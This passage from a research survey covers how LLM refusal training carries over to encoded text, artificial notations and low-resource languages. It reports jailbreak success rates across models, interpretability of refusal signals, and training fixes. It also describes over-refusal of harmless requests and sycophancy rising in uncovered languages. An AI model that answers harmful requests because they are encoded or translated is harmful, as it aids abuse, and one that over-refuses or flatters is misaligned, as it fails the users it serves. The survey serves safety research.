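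Hong and colleagues provide some early evidence. They tested six hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and five small open models with the same attacks and 100 harmful requests. Attacks turned a safe response to the plain request into a harmful one in 20.4% of cases for the hosted models and 21.2% for the small ones. They did the reverse, turning a harmful response into a safe one, in 4.2% of cases for the hosted models and 20.3% for the small ones. In some of these cases, the small models had failed to understand the rewritten request.

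On these figures, the more capable group was not clearly better at resisting attacks. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because many of the attacks were not prompt rewriting and the two groups differed in safety training as well as ability. The gap between 4.2% and 20.3% also depends partly on how many plain requests each group answered, since an attack can only remove a harmful answer that the model gave to the plain request. A better test would measure both understanding and refusal in successive models from one developer.

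The prediction is most plausible for ciphers and languages, because a model can become fluent in a particular notation or language and its developer can add refusals in it. Genetic search isn't tied to one kind of wording. If a model learns to recognise one kind, prompts of that kind score badly, and the search can move on to another.

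## Encoded text

An encoding rewrites text by a fixed rule that anyone who knows it can reverse. Encoded text is the clearest test of what safety training covers, because encoding changes a request's form but not its content. If a model refuses a harmful request in plain English but answers the encoded version, the content cannot explain the difference.

### Why an encoding isolates coverage

Other kinds of rewriting are harder to interpret, because a translation or a change of tense can alter the request itself. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about, and a query, which is how it asks. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, so a jailbreak changes the query but not the concept. But a new query often introduces competing objectives by adding a fictional setting or an instruction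 that makes refusing awkward, neither of which an encoding requires.

A reversible rule also makes measurement easier. A program can turn a response back into English before a judge grades it. Researchers can check how well a model reads the encoding by comparing its decoded text with the original, and they can encode harmless requests with the same rule as harmful ones.

A reversible encoding preserves the information in a sentence, but a model may still misread the encoded version or fail to read it at all. The encoded sentence can contain several times as many tokens as the original, in combinations that rarely appeared in the model's pretraining data.

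### Three regimes

Suppose a customer of the streaming service asks in a simple code how the film ends. There are three possible regimes:

- The assistant cannot read the code. It gives nothing away, but it could not have helped with a harmless question in that code either.
- The assistant reads the question and reveals the ending, because its refusal training does not carry over to the code.
- The assistant reads the question and refuses.

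Only the second case is a coverage failure. The attack success rate is low in both the first and third cases, so a low rate alone can't show whether a model is safe or just failed to decode the text.

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, separated these outcomes for five small open models. The models gave harmful answers to 22.9% of plain harmful requests, mostly because one older model, Mistral 7B, refused very little. When the same requests were in a standard computer encoding, the rate fell to 0.1%, but 65.6% of the responses showed that the model had misunderstood the request. For example, Mistral 7B answered one with a recipe for tomato sauce. Of the 343 responses that had been harmful in plain text, 299 became misunderstandings and only 34 became safe responses. A test that counted only harmful answers would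 have recorded a large gain in safety. Maddula did not test encoded harmless requests. The judge model also labeled responses as misunderstandings more readily than a human annotator did, so the 65.6% may be too high.

A high refusal rate can mislead in a similar way. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain English and in an encoding that all four could decode. Every model refused at least 91% of the encoded harmful requests, but Llama-3.1-8B also refused 99% of the encoded harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 30%. In plain English, Llama refused only 10% of the harmless requests. Llama could decode the encoded requests, but its refusals no longer depended on whether they were harmful.

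The sentence that introduced the encoding caused much of this refusal. When Zhang and colleagues put the same sentence in front of ordinary English, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. Mistral-7B refused every request in a second encoding, which it could not read at all. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, and only one reported how often models wrongly refused harmless text after the transformation.

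### The alignment–utility asymmetry

Since 2023, researchers including Wei and colleagues had used ciphers mainly to show that encoded requests could get past refusals, usually without measuring how well the same models did ordinary tasks in the same cipher. Li and colleagues measured both, using artificial notations that look unlike natural language but are reversible and simple enough that decoding should not require much reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, initially scored zero on every ordinary task in the main notation and gave no harmful answers in it, which is the first regime. The researchers therefore adapted each model to the notation by fine-tuning it or putting examples in the prompt.

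They then compared four quantities. *U*ₒ and *U*ₜ measure task utility, the average score on ordinary problems, for the original plain text and the transformed text. *A*ₒ and *A*ₜ measure alignment failure on original and transformed text, which for harmful requests is the attack success rate. A program turns any transformed output back into English before scoring, so that both forms are scored the same way.

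If a model responded only to meaning, *U*ₒ would roughly equal *U*ₜ, and *A*ₒ would roughly equal *A*ₜ. Li and colleagues measure departures from this invariance target without assuming that any model meets it. Because a point of utility is not comparable with a point of alignment failure, they measure how much each quantity changes when the form changes.

The utility problems came from three benchmarks: exam questions across many subjects, school science questions and mathematical word problems. The three test sets and the set of harmful requests each had 100 items. A response counted as harmful only if two judge models both gave it at least 3 out of 5 for harm.

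After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful answers to 13.3% of plain requests and 74.3% of transformed ones. Its exam score was 62.7% in plain text and 53.0% in the notation, though it scored slightly higher in the notation on science and mathematics. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was given examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 2.3% of plain requests and 43.0% of transformed ones, while none of its utility scores changed by more than 7.3 points. For Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate rose from 0% to 12.0%. Li and colleagues call this pattern alignment–utility asymmetry.

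Results varied more among the small open models. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to about 80% of requests in either form, which left little room for an increase. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers rose from 3.7% to 67.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 75.0% to 4.7%, so it kept only part of its ability.

Li and colleagues found smaller increases in two other kinds of alignment failure. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user instead of giving the better-supported answer, rose from 52.0% to 68.7% of test items for Gemini 3 Flash and from 56.0% to 70.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers tested social bias with questions that the accompanying text does not answer, such as whether a janitor or a professor did better at school. The share of answers that followed the stereotype rose from 2.0% to 15.7% for Gemini and from 7.3% to 28.7% for GPT-4.1 mini. Some of that increase could come from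 poorer reading, since a model that misses part of a passage may guess.

### What the adaptation contributed

In the main runs, harmful requests with harmful answers, all in the notation, made up a tenth of both the fine-tuning data and the examples in the prompt. A model adapted this way may have learned to answer harmful requests in the notation, which is different from failing to extend its refusals to the notation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this for the in-context runs, and they repeated several experiments with only harmless examples.

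| Model | Adaptation | Harmful examples | Attack success rate, plain text | Attack success rate, transformed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 10% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama3-8B | Fine-tuning | 10% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Llama3-8B | Fine-tuning | None | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-7B | Fine-tuning | 10% | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-7B | Fine-tuning | None | 17.3% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | In context | 10% | 2.3% | 43.0% |
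| Gemini 3 Flash | In context | None | 1% | 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | In context | 10% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | In context | None | 0% | 28% |

The Llama3-8B run without harmful examples is cleaner evidence than the headline figures. The model's three utility scores in the notation were within about three points of its plain-text scores, yet it gave harmful answers to 40.3% of transformed requests and 1.7% of plain ones. Refusal can therefore fail to carry over even when nothing in the adaptation data encourages harmful answers. In one such run, the model refused only 10% of the transformed harmful requests, gave harmful answers to 41%, and gave unclear responses to the other 49%.

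For Gemini 3 Flash, about three quarters of the headline increase depended on the harmful examples. Claude 4 Sonnet, by contrast, gave more harmful answers without them. Perhaps the harmful examples made it more cautious, but the study did not test this.

Fine-tuning also raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 0% to 13.3% and lowered its plain-text exam score from 79.3% to 62.7%. Part of its 74.3% may therefore reflect a general weakening of refusals. In the harmless-only Llama3-8B run, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose only from 0% to 1.7%, so a general weakening can't explain much of that model's 40.3%.

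In the most direct test of coverage, Li and colleagues added the same refusal examples to Llama3-8B's adaptation data, written in plain English for one run and in the notation for another. The model still gave harmful answers to 38.3% of transformed requests when the examples were in plain English, but only 8.3% when they were in the notation, and utility barely changed. The runs differed only in the form of the refusal examples, so missing coverage accounts for most of the failure for this model and notation.

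Another possible objection is that the harmful requests were easier than the utility problems, since a request for an article allows many right answers and a mathematical problem has only one. To check this, the researchers rewrote the 100 harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, for example by replacing the trafficking of endangered species with their protection. Across four fine-tuned models, using the notation lowered success on these harmless requests by 0.7 to 4.4 points and raised the attack success rate by 51 to 64 points.

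The response format also affected the size of the gap. In the main fine-tuning runs, the models restated harmless questions in plain English before answering them, but did not restate harmful requests. When the researchers dropped the restatement for both kinds, the harmless-only Llama3-8B model gave harmful answers to 41.3% of transformed requests, almost the same as before. When they required it for both, the rate fell to 14.3%. Restating a request in plain English puts it in a form that the model's safety training covered.

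Each percentage in the main results comes from only 100 requests, so sampling error is about 10 points either way for Gemini's 43.0% and 6 points for Claude's 12.0%. Li and colleagues report narrower ranges because theirs reflect variation between runs on the same requests. The gaps between plain and transformed text are much larger than the sampling error, but smaller differences between models may fall within it. Tests with 300 requests gave similar gaps for three models, although the extra 200 requests add little variety because they were rewordings of the original 100. A human annotator agreed with the automatic labels for 93.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's responses to the 300 transformed requests.

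In three-turn conversations, the harmless-only Llama3-8B model's failure rate rose only from 12.7% in plain text to 15.3% in the notation. The gap on single requests may therefore overstate the gap in longer conversations.

### Reading ability and exposure

A model that is better at decoding text can be more vulnerable to encoded requests, as the comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 suggested. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested five commercial models, now several generations old, on nine ciphers and encodings. The models could decode only a few of them, and the researchers conclude that models understand only the encodings that occur in their pretraining data. They could not inspect that data, so they inferred this from which encodings are common.

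Safety training can distort measurements of how well a model reads encoded text. Maskey and colleagues asked the models only to decode text. On the four simplest encodings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of harmless passages exactly but only 46% of harmful instructions. The researchers treat such a drop as over-refusal, because decoding an instruction doesn't mean carrying it out. A test that used only harmful text would therefore underestimate the model's reading ability.

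Li and colleagues showed the link between reading and exposure more directly by progressively corrupting the notation. In one series, Llama3-8B moved from the second regime to the first, as its mathematics score fell from 62.0% to 1.3% and its rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 0.7%.

With a different kind of corruption, the rate of harmful answers was still 45% after all three benchmark scores had fallen to 1% or lower. In a human audit at this level of corruption, 40% of the model's responses to matching harmless requests were still at least partly relevant, so the model understood more of the text than its benchmark scores suggested. A model needs details to answer an exam question correctly, but it can start writing an article with only a rough idea of the subject. A low benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model is in the first regime.

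A model may also be able to read a text when asked to but not use that ability when it responds. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) studied ten open models on Arabic and Hindi requests in Latin letters and on English requests with some characters changed. One test asked a model to pick the meaning of a request from four close alternatives, without writing a response that could count as a refusal. Qwen3-4B chose correctly in 78.5% of trials with Arabic requests in Latin letters, but it refused only 5% of such requests, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

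The models refused fewer of the rewritten requests, but they mostly did not give harmful answers instead. An average of 64.2% of the ten models' responses to Arabic requests in Latin letters were off topic. Only 1.0% of all 12,000 responses, including those to requests in their usual script, contained specific harmful content, and the rate was at most 4.5% for each model on each rewritten form. The models behaved as if they were in the first regime, even when the test showed that they could recover the meaning. The responses were no longer than 96 tokens, but a smaller check with longer responses found a similarly low rate.

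These results seem to conflict with the high rates Li and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues had adapted their models to work in the notation, while Bin Safi tested models as their developers released them. Adaptation may lead a model to use in every response an ability it previously showed only on request. Bin Safi also found that models refused more often in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting when they first converted the request to its usual script. Restating requests in plain English had a similar effect in the earlier experiment.

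Bin Safi suggests that larger models, which read rewritten text more fluently, may move from the first regime into the second. The largest model in that study, with 27 billion parameters, had the highest rate of specific harmful answers to Arabic in Latin letters, at only 4.0%. In two adapted open models with 31 and 70 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that harmful answers rose from 11% to 67% and from 2% to 63%, while no utility score changed by more than four points.

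Some commercial models avoided this outcome. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant gave harmful answers to 1% of transformed requests and refused nearly all the others, usually by switching back to plain English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty refusals to all prompts in the notation. Li and colleagues attributed this to changes in the provider's filters and left both models out of their results. Such a filter prevents harmful answers, but it also blocks harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the model itself would have distinguished the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

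### Internal translation or a shallow mapping

Li and colleagues leave open how an adapted model handles the notation. It might translate the text internally into something close to its representation of plain English, or it might learn a shallower mapping with only a weak connection to refusal. If the translation is complete, the model's usual refusals should carry over.

They examined this in Llama3-8B, which processes text in a series of layers. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell harmful plain requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to requests in the notation. They measured the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. In the middle layers, this probability was about 99% for plain text and 80% for the notation. In the early layers, the classifier did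 no better than guessing on the notation. The model's internal activity therefore reflects some of the harm in a transformed request, but in later layers and less clearly than for plain English.

For each harmful request in the notation, the researchers then replaced part of the model's internal activity with its activity on the plain version. In the model adapted without harmful examples, harmful answers fell from 52% to 2%. The mechanism behind its refusals evidently still worked when it received the usual signal. This does not settle the question of translation, because fine-tuning had trained the model to restate harmless text in plain English, and a model using examples in the prompt may work differently.

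*How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports a similar weakening in three other small open models. When harmful prompts were written in a cipher, the internal signal associated with detecting harm fell by 66% to 88%. In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose above its level for harmless prompts only in layers after a component that helps trigger refusal. If that component acts before the model has interpreted the text, detecting the harm in later layers may not be enough to produce a refusal.

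## Languages and dialects with little safety data

About 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, so gaps in safety training for these languages affect many people who are not attempting a jailbreak.

### From the 2023 result to later models

The best-known result in this area is for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to the model and translated its responses back into English for people to label. GPT-4 answered 79% of the requests in low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in English.

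The 79% figure is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of four low-resource languages. The rates for the individual languages ranged from 16% to 53% and averaged about 35%. The combined rate for four high-resource languages was 11%. In two of the low-resource languages, about two thirds of the responses were unclear, often because GPT-4 named the language or translated the request instead of responding to it. As with encoded text, failing to understand a request partly protected the model.

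Later commercial models do much better on plain translated requests. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) put the same 520 requests to GPT-4o in ten languages, and it gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% in each language. Bengali is the only one of these languages that allows a direct comparison with a weak result from 2023, and its rate fell from 13% for GPT-4 to 0.8% for GPT-4o. The requests had already been public for some time, so developers may have trained on them.

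Small open models from 2024 still had gaps as wide as GPT-4's. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the requests in English and 51% in its worst language. On a second set of 200 requests, English was the safest language for three of the four open models that Atil and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4, however, gave unsafe answers to 6% of the requests in English, tied for its highest rate in any of the ten languages.

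Researchers also disagree about which languages count as low-resource. Yong, Menghini and Bach placed Bengali in the middle group, while Atil and colleagues placed it in the lowest. Other studies count Polish and Czech as low-resource, although both have far more text and software than Hausa. Averages for "low-resource languages" may therefore cover quite different languages in different studies.

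### Item response theory

A failure rate doesn't show why a model failed. Suppose the streaming service's assistant refuses 90% of English questions about endings and 70% of the same questions in Welsh. Its refusals may be weaker in Welsh, the questions may be harder to recognise, or a few may be bad translations. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these possibilities with a method from educational testing.

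A pupil's exam score depends on the exam as well as the pupil. Item response theory gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and estimates them from the record of who got which questions right. The probability of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, which a logistic curve converts into a number between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if ability is one point higher than difficulty, 88% if two points higher, and 27% if one point lower.

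In the safety version, the pupils are models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues add terms for language:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | Meaning | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's basic level of safety | Model |
| δ | How far that level shifts in another language | Model and language |
| β | The prompt's difficulty in English | Prompt |
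| γ | Extra difficulty that a language adds to every prompt | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of one prompt in one language | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are zero. The researchers call τ the cross-lingual safety gap. It measures how much harder a particular prompt is in a particular language than the other terms would predict.

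In an invented example, the streaming assistant has a safety level of θ = 3 and the question "Does the hero die?" has a difficulty of β = 1, with α = 1. In English, the chance of a refusal is σ(3 − 1), or 88%. In Welsh, the assistant is less safe (δ = −0.2) and every question is harder (γ = 0.3), so the chance is σ(2.8 − 1.3), or 82%.

A second question, "Does the hero kick the bucket?", is equally difficult in English, but a careless translator renders it word for word, so the Welsh version is about an actual bucket. If this adds τ = 1.5, the chance of a refusal drops to σ(2.8 − 2.8), or 50%. The overall Welsh refusal rate would combine the two questions, whereas separating δ and τ shows that the translation problem is in the second. More Welsh refusals in the training data could improve δ, but they wouldn't correct the translation.

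γ and τ are hard to separate because adding one point to a language's γ and subtracting one from all its τ values leaves every prediction unchanged. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most other τ values towards zero unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Estimates of τ from two halves of the data agreed well (r = 0.90), but the estimates depend more on the choice of reference language. When the researchers replaced English with other languages, the lists of the 100 largest gaps had on average a little over half their entries in common.

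### What 1.9 million responses showed

Zhang and colleagues used 315 harmful prompts in ten languages from an existing test set, MultiJail. They tested 16 commercial models from five families, mostly smaller and cheaper versions, with up to four settings for how random the output was. Each of the resulting 61 configurations responded ten times to every prompt in every language, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 classified each response as safe or unsafe, and two human evaluators agreed with its classifications on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

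Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English, which the researchers had expected to be the safest language. These 22 included all the Grok and DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. For Grok, 22% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12% to 15% in the three lowest-resource languages.

The researchers used another model to check Grok's responses in English and those three languages for signs of incomprehension. It found them in about 2% of responses, too few to explain the difference. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from the configurations that did worst in English, and confirmed that the English responses complied in detail while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

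The 22 configurations are not fully independent, since they come from about six underlying models. On a second test set, with different prompts and machine translation, the reversal again appeared in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but these included eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok. The reversal seems to be real, but whether a given model shows it depends partly on the prompts.

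Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for the differences between languages, beginning with weaker ability. The GPT and Claude models generally had negative values of δ, meaning they were less safe outside English than their English results would predict. Grok and DeepSeek had mostly positive values. Weaker ability can therefore explain part of the problem in some model families, but not a general decline. Models also responded less consistently in low-resource languages, with more prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

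To test the second explanation, mistranslation, the researchers compared τ with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation. Native speakers also rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings were almost unrelated to τ. But six of the 50 largest gaps came from severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Several of these translations had lost the harmful meaning, so a model could answer a fairly innocent question and still get an unsafe verdict.

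The third explanation is that some concepts do not carry over between languages even when the translation is accurate. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translation ratings and very large gaps. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution, in 12 of the prompts. In five of the 12, the wording also sounded less threatening or less specific in the target language. Large gaps were more common for physical subjects such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination. These findings are suggestive, but without a comparison group of small-gap prompts, it is hard to say whether 12 out of 30 is unusual.

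Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap has several connected causes. Language and type of harm together accounted for only 8% of the variation in τ, and the other 92% was specific to individual prompts. Because τ is defined as whatever the other terms leave unexplained, a large value shows where to look for a problem but not what the problem is.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Other studies examine the internals of open models to find where refusals fail. A model may fail to detect a harmful request in a language it handles poorly. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, traced the difficulty of extending safety across languages to pretraining. If the pretraining data contains little Hausa, a developer who adds Hausa refusals later starts with a model that is less capable in the language.

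More recent work suggests that models often recognize harmful prompts in lower-resource languages but don't refuse them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compares refusals of harmful and harmless prompts across groups of languages. In lower-resource languages, models often answered harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to follow instructions. The researchers could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the model's internal activity, including in some languages where it rarely refused. When they strengthened an internal refusal signal taken from high-resource languages, the refusals returned, though lower-resource languages needed a stronger signal.

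*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that, for most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than a tenth of the refusal signal that they did in English. The signal weakened similarly for enciphered prompts.

These findings qualify an earlier claim that models use the same internal signal for refusal in every language. The evidence for that claim came from 14 languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that only one, Yoruba, is low-resource by the usual criteria. In additional low-resource languages, how well the signal transferred depended on how well safety training had worked in the source language. A developer therefore probably can't rely on a refusal signal from just any language to work in others.

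### The reward gap

A developer can also measure how strongly a model prefers a safe response without waiting for it to write one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, do this with a quantity they call the reward gap. They take a harmful request, a safe response and an unsafe response, and compute how probable the model finds each response:

reward gap = (log probability of safe response ÷ its length) − (log probability of unsafe response ÷ its length)

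Length is the number of tokens. Dividing by it matters because longer texts have a lower total probability simply from having more tokens, and refusals are usually short.

Suppose the streaming assistant gives a ten-token refusal a log probability of −8, or −0.8 per token, and a twenty-token summary of the ending −46, or −2.3 per token. The reward gap is 1.5, so the refusal's average token is about 4.5 times (e¹·⁵) as probable as the summary's. In Welsh, the averages might be −2.0 and −2.1, a gap of only 0.1. The refusal still scores slightly higher, but a small change in the question could reverse that.

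Zhao and colleagues measured the reward gap in six languages for three small open models from 2024, using 100 translated examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, where 9% of attacks succeeded, and about 0.05 in the two lowest-resource languages, where 55% and 57% succeeded. For Gemma-2-9B, ranking the six languages by reward gap gave the same order as ranking them by safety. For the other two models, the two rankings differed only by swaps between adjacent languages.

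The measure works less well for comparing models. Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 1.87 in English and an attack success rate of 13%, whereas Gemma had a gap of 0.76 in Arabic but a rate of only 4%. A small gap could also mean that the model barely understands the language and so has little basis for preferring one response over the other.

The researchers then trained models to reduce the difference between languages. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimization, multiplies the gap in the target language by a constant, subtracts the gap in English, and penalises the square of the result. With a constant of 1, the Welsh assistant starts with a penalty of (0.1 − 1.5)², or 1.96. If training raises its Welsh gap to 1.0, the penalty falls to 0.25. A second penalty keeps the model's internal activity on English requests close to what it was before training, so that its English responses don't deteriorate.

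Ordinary preference training uses each translated pair to teach the model to distinguish safe from unsafe responses, so translation errors affect it directly. This method instead sets a target from English, where the model already makes the distinction well. Each example gets less weight as the model approaches the target, and if the gap between safe and unsafe responses exceeds the target, training reduces it.

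Using 100 preference pairs and their translations into six languages, the method reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% for direct preference optimization on the same data. The method reduced the rate from 50% to 12% and from 38% to 11% in the two lowest-resource languages, and from 15% to 2% in English. General knowledge and conversation scores hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as failed only if the model gave a meaningful refusal, so off-topic responses may inflate the rates in languages the models handle poorly.

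Gemma-2-9B improved less. Its average rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. The rate fell from 2.5% to 0.6% in English and from 20% to 17% in the model's weakest language, so the gap between the two narrowed only slightly.

### Refusals in twelve European languages

Developers could avoid much of this work if refusals learned in English carried over to other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether they do in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They created more than 4,000 preference pairs in each of twelve European languages, always with a refusal as the preferred response. They started from two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other people had largely removed, so that the effects of the new training would be easier to see.

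They trained each model on different mixtures of languages. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that the models answered. The lower-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, lower-resource | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
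| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All twelve languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough. Their larger model answered 9.1% of harmful requests in the lower-resource group after English-only training and 0.8% after training in all twelve languages. However, the full mixture contained twelve times as many examples as the English one, so the extra data could explain some of the improvement.

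In the smaller model, English-only training gave a lower average for the lower-resource group than the full mixture did, but the model often stopped replying in the user's language. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of responses in the right language fell by almost 40%, which a test that counted only harmful answers would have missed.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples in each. Refusals learned in English and French carried over best to other languages. The model trained only on Latvian answered 8% of harmful requests in Latvian and 35% of those in English. Refusals carried over more easily between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do well to choose languages whose refusals are likely to carry over to related ones.

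Training hardly changed scores on a test of general knowledge, but it made the smaller model's writing less fluent and less correct, especially in the lower-resource languages. The main tests did not measure over-refusal, which matters because every preferred response in the training data was a refusal, and work on Singlish shows that such data can make a model refuse harmless requests.

### Singlish and the cost of one-sided data

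Singlish is a creole spoken in Singapore that combines English with elements of Malay, Tamil and several varieties of Chinese. Safety data in standard English may not cover it. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) started with SEA-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages with no explicit safety training. They built prompts from posts on Singaporean forums instead of translating English ones, so the prompts reflected Singlish as people write it.

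The training set had 25,000 examples, half with harmful prompts and half with harmless ones. Each harmful prompt came with a refusal and the model's original harmful response, while each harmless prompt had only a good response. The researchers compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the good responses. Direct preference optimization requires a good and a bad response to the same prompt, so it could use only the harmful prompts. Kahneman–Tversky optimization uses individual responses marked as good or bad, so it could use both kinds of prompt.

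| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.3% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 92.7% | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization | 99.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then Kahneman–Tversky optimization | 99.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |

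Direct preference optimization made the model refuse more than two thirds of harmless prompts. The training data seems to be the main cause. When Lim and colleagues applied Kahneman–Tversky optimization after fine-tuning, the over-refusal rate was 30.6% with harmful prompts alone and 1.0% when harmless prompts were included. Training on harmful prompts alone rewards only refusals, so it doesn't teach the model when to answer.

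The study's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but in its results the best combined method reduced toxicity from 50.5% to 8.7%, or by about 83%. The 99% figure instead matches the refusal rate of 99.6%. That rate is hard to reconcile with 8.7% toxicity, since it leaves at most 0.4% of responses that could be toxic answers. The toxicity detector probably flagged some refusals, perhaps for repeating offensive words from the prompt.

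The improvement had a small cost elsewhere. General benchmark scores fell by about 3% on average after the combined training.

### Languages that training leaves out

Training in one set of languages doesn't necessarily help the others. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this for sycophancy in six open models and 38 languages. The researchers gave each model an opinion and two fixed replies, one agreeing and one either disagreeing or refusing, and recorded which reply had the higher probability per token under the model. The models wrote nothing themselves, so poor grammar on their part could not affect the result.

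All six models were 11 to 36 percentage points more sycophantic in languages almost absent from instruction training than in high-resource languages. The difference was about the same for dangerous and harmless topics. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it was 20 points for topics such as illegal activity and 18 points for neutral topics.

The developers of Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages, had worked specifically on certain lower-resource languages. Both models were about as sycophantic in the low-resource group as in high-resource languages, but much more sycophantic in languages that their training had left out. Sarvam-M had the largest increase of the six models. Shah and colleagues conclude that training coverage matters more than size, although a comparison of six models with different designs can't establish this.

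They also found that sycophancy was higher in languages where the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, produces more tokens per word. Text split into more tokens may be harder for a model to connect to what it learned in safety training. But the study defines a word as text between spaces, and three of the languages in its least-covered group, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, do not normally put spaces between words. This alone raises their token counts per "word", so the correlation may partly reflect differences in writing systems.

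### A field that works mostly in English

Few researchers study these problems outside English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even widely used languages other than English received little attention, and researchers rarely studied any of them on its own. Papers about English often did not make clear that their results applied only to English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

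Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, who ran the Hausa experiment, have since published a systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). They found 50 relevant studies among about 1,500 records. African languages had fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions, and most test sets were translations. The review covers only studies published in English, so it may miss local work.

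Researchers often translate English test prompts because translation is cheap and lets them compare the same request across languages. But it also introduces errors that are hard to see without a native speaker. When Zhang and colleagues checked MultiJail, 11% of the rated translations had noticeable or serious problems, although the dataset's creators had described it as natively translated. The English originals had problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or open to a harmless reading, so a model might score worse for properly answering them.

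Better translation would fix only some of this. A test written in America covers American institutions and slurs, so a translation of it won't cover a dangerous product sold in a Nigerian market. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case in which a model's responses to Hausa speakers described toxic local products as safe for people, a failure that translating a list of English requests would not have revealed.

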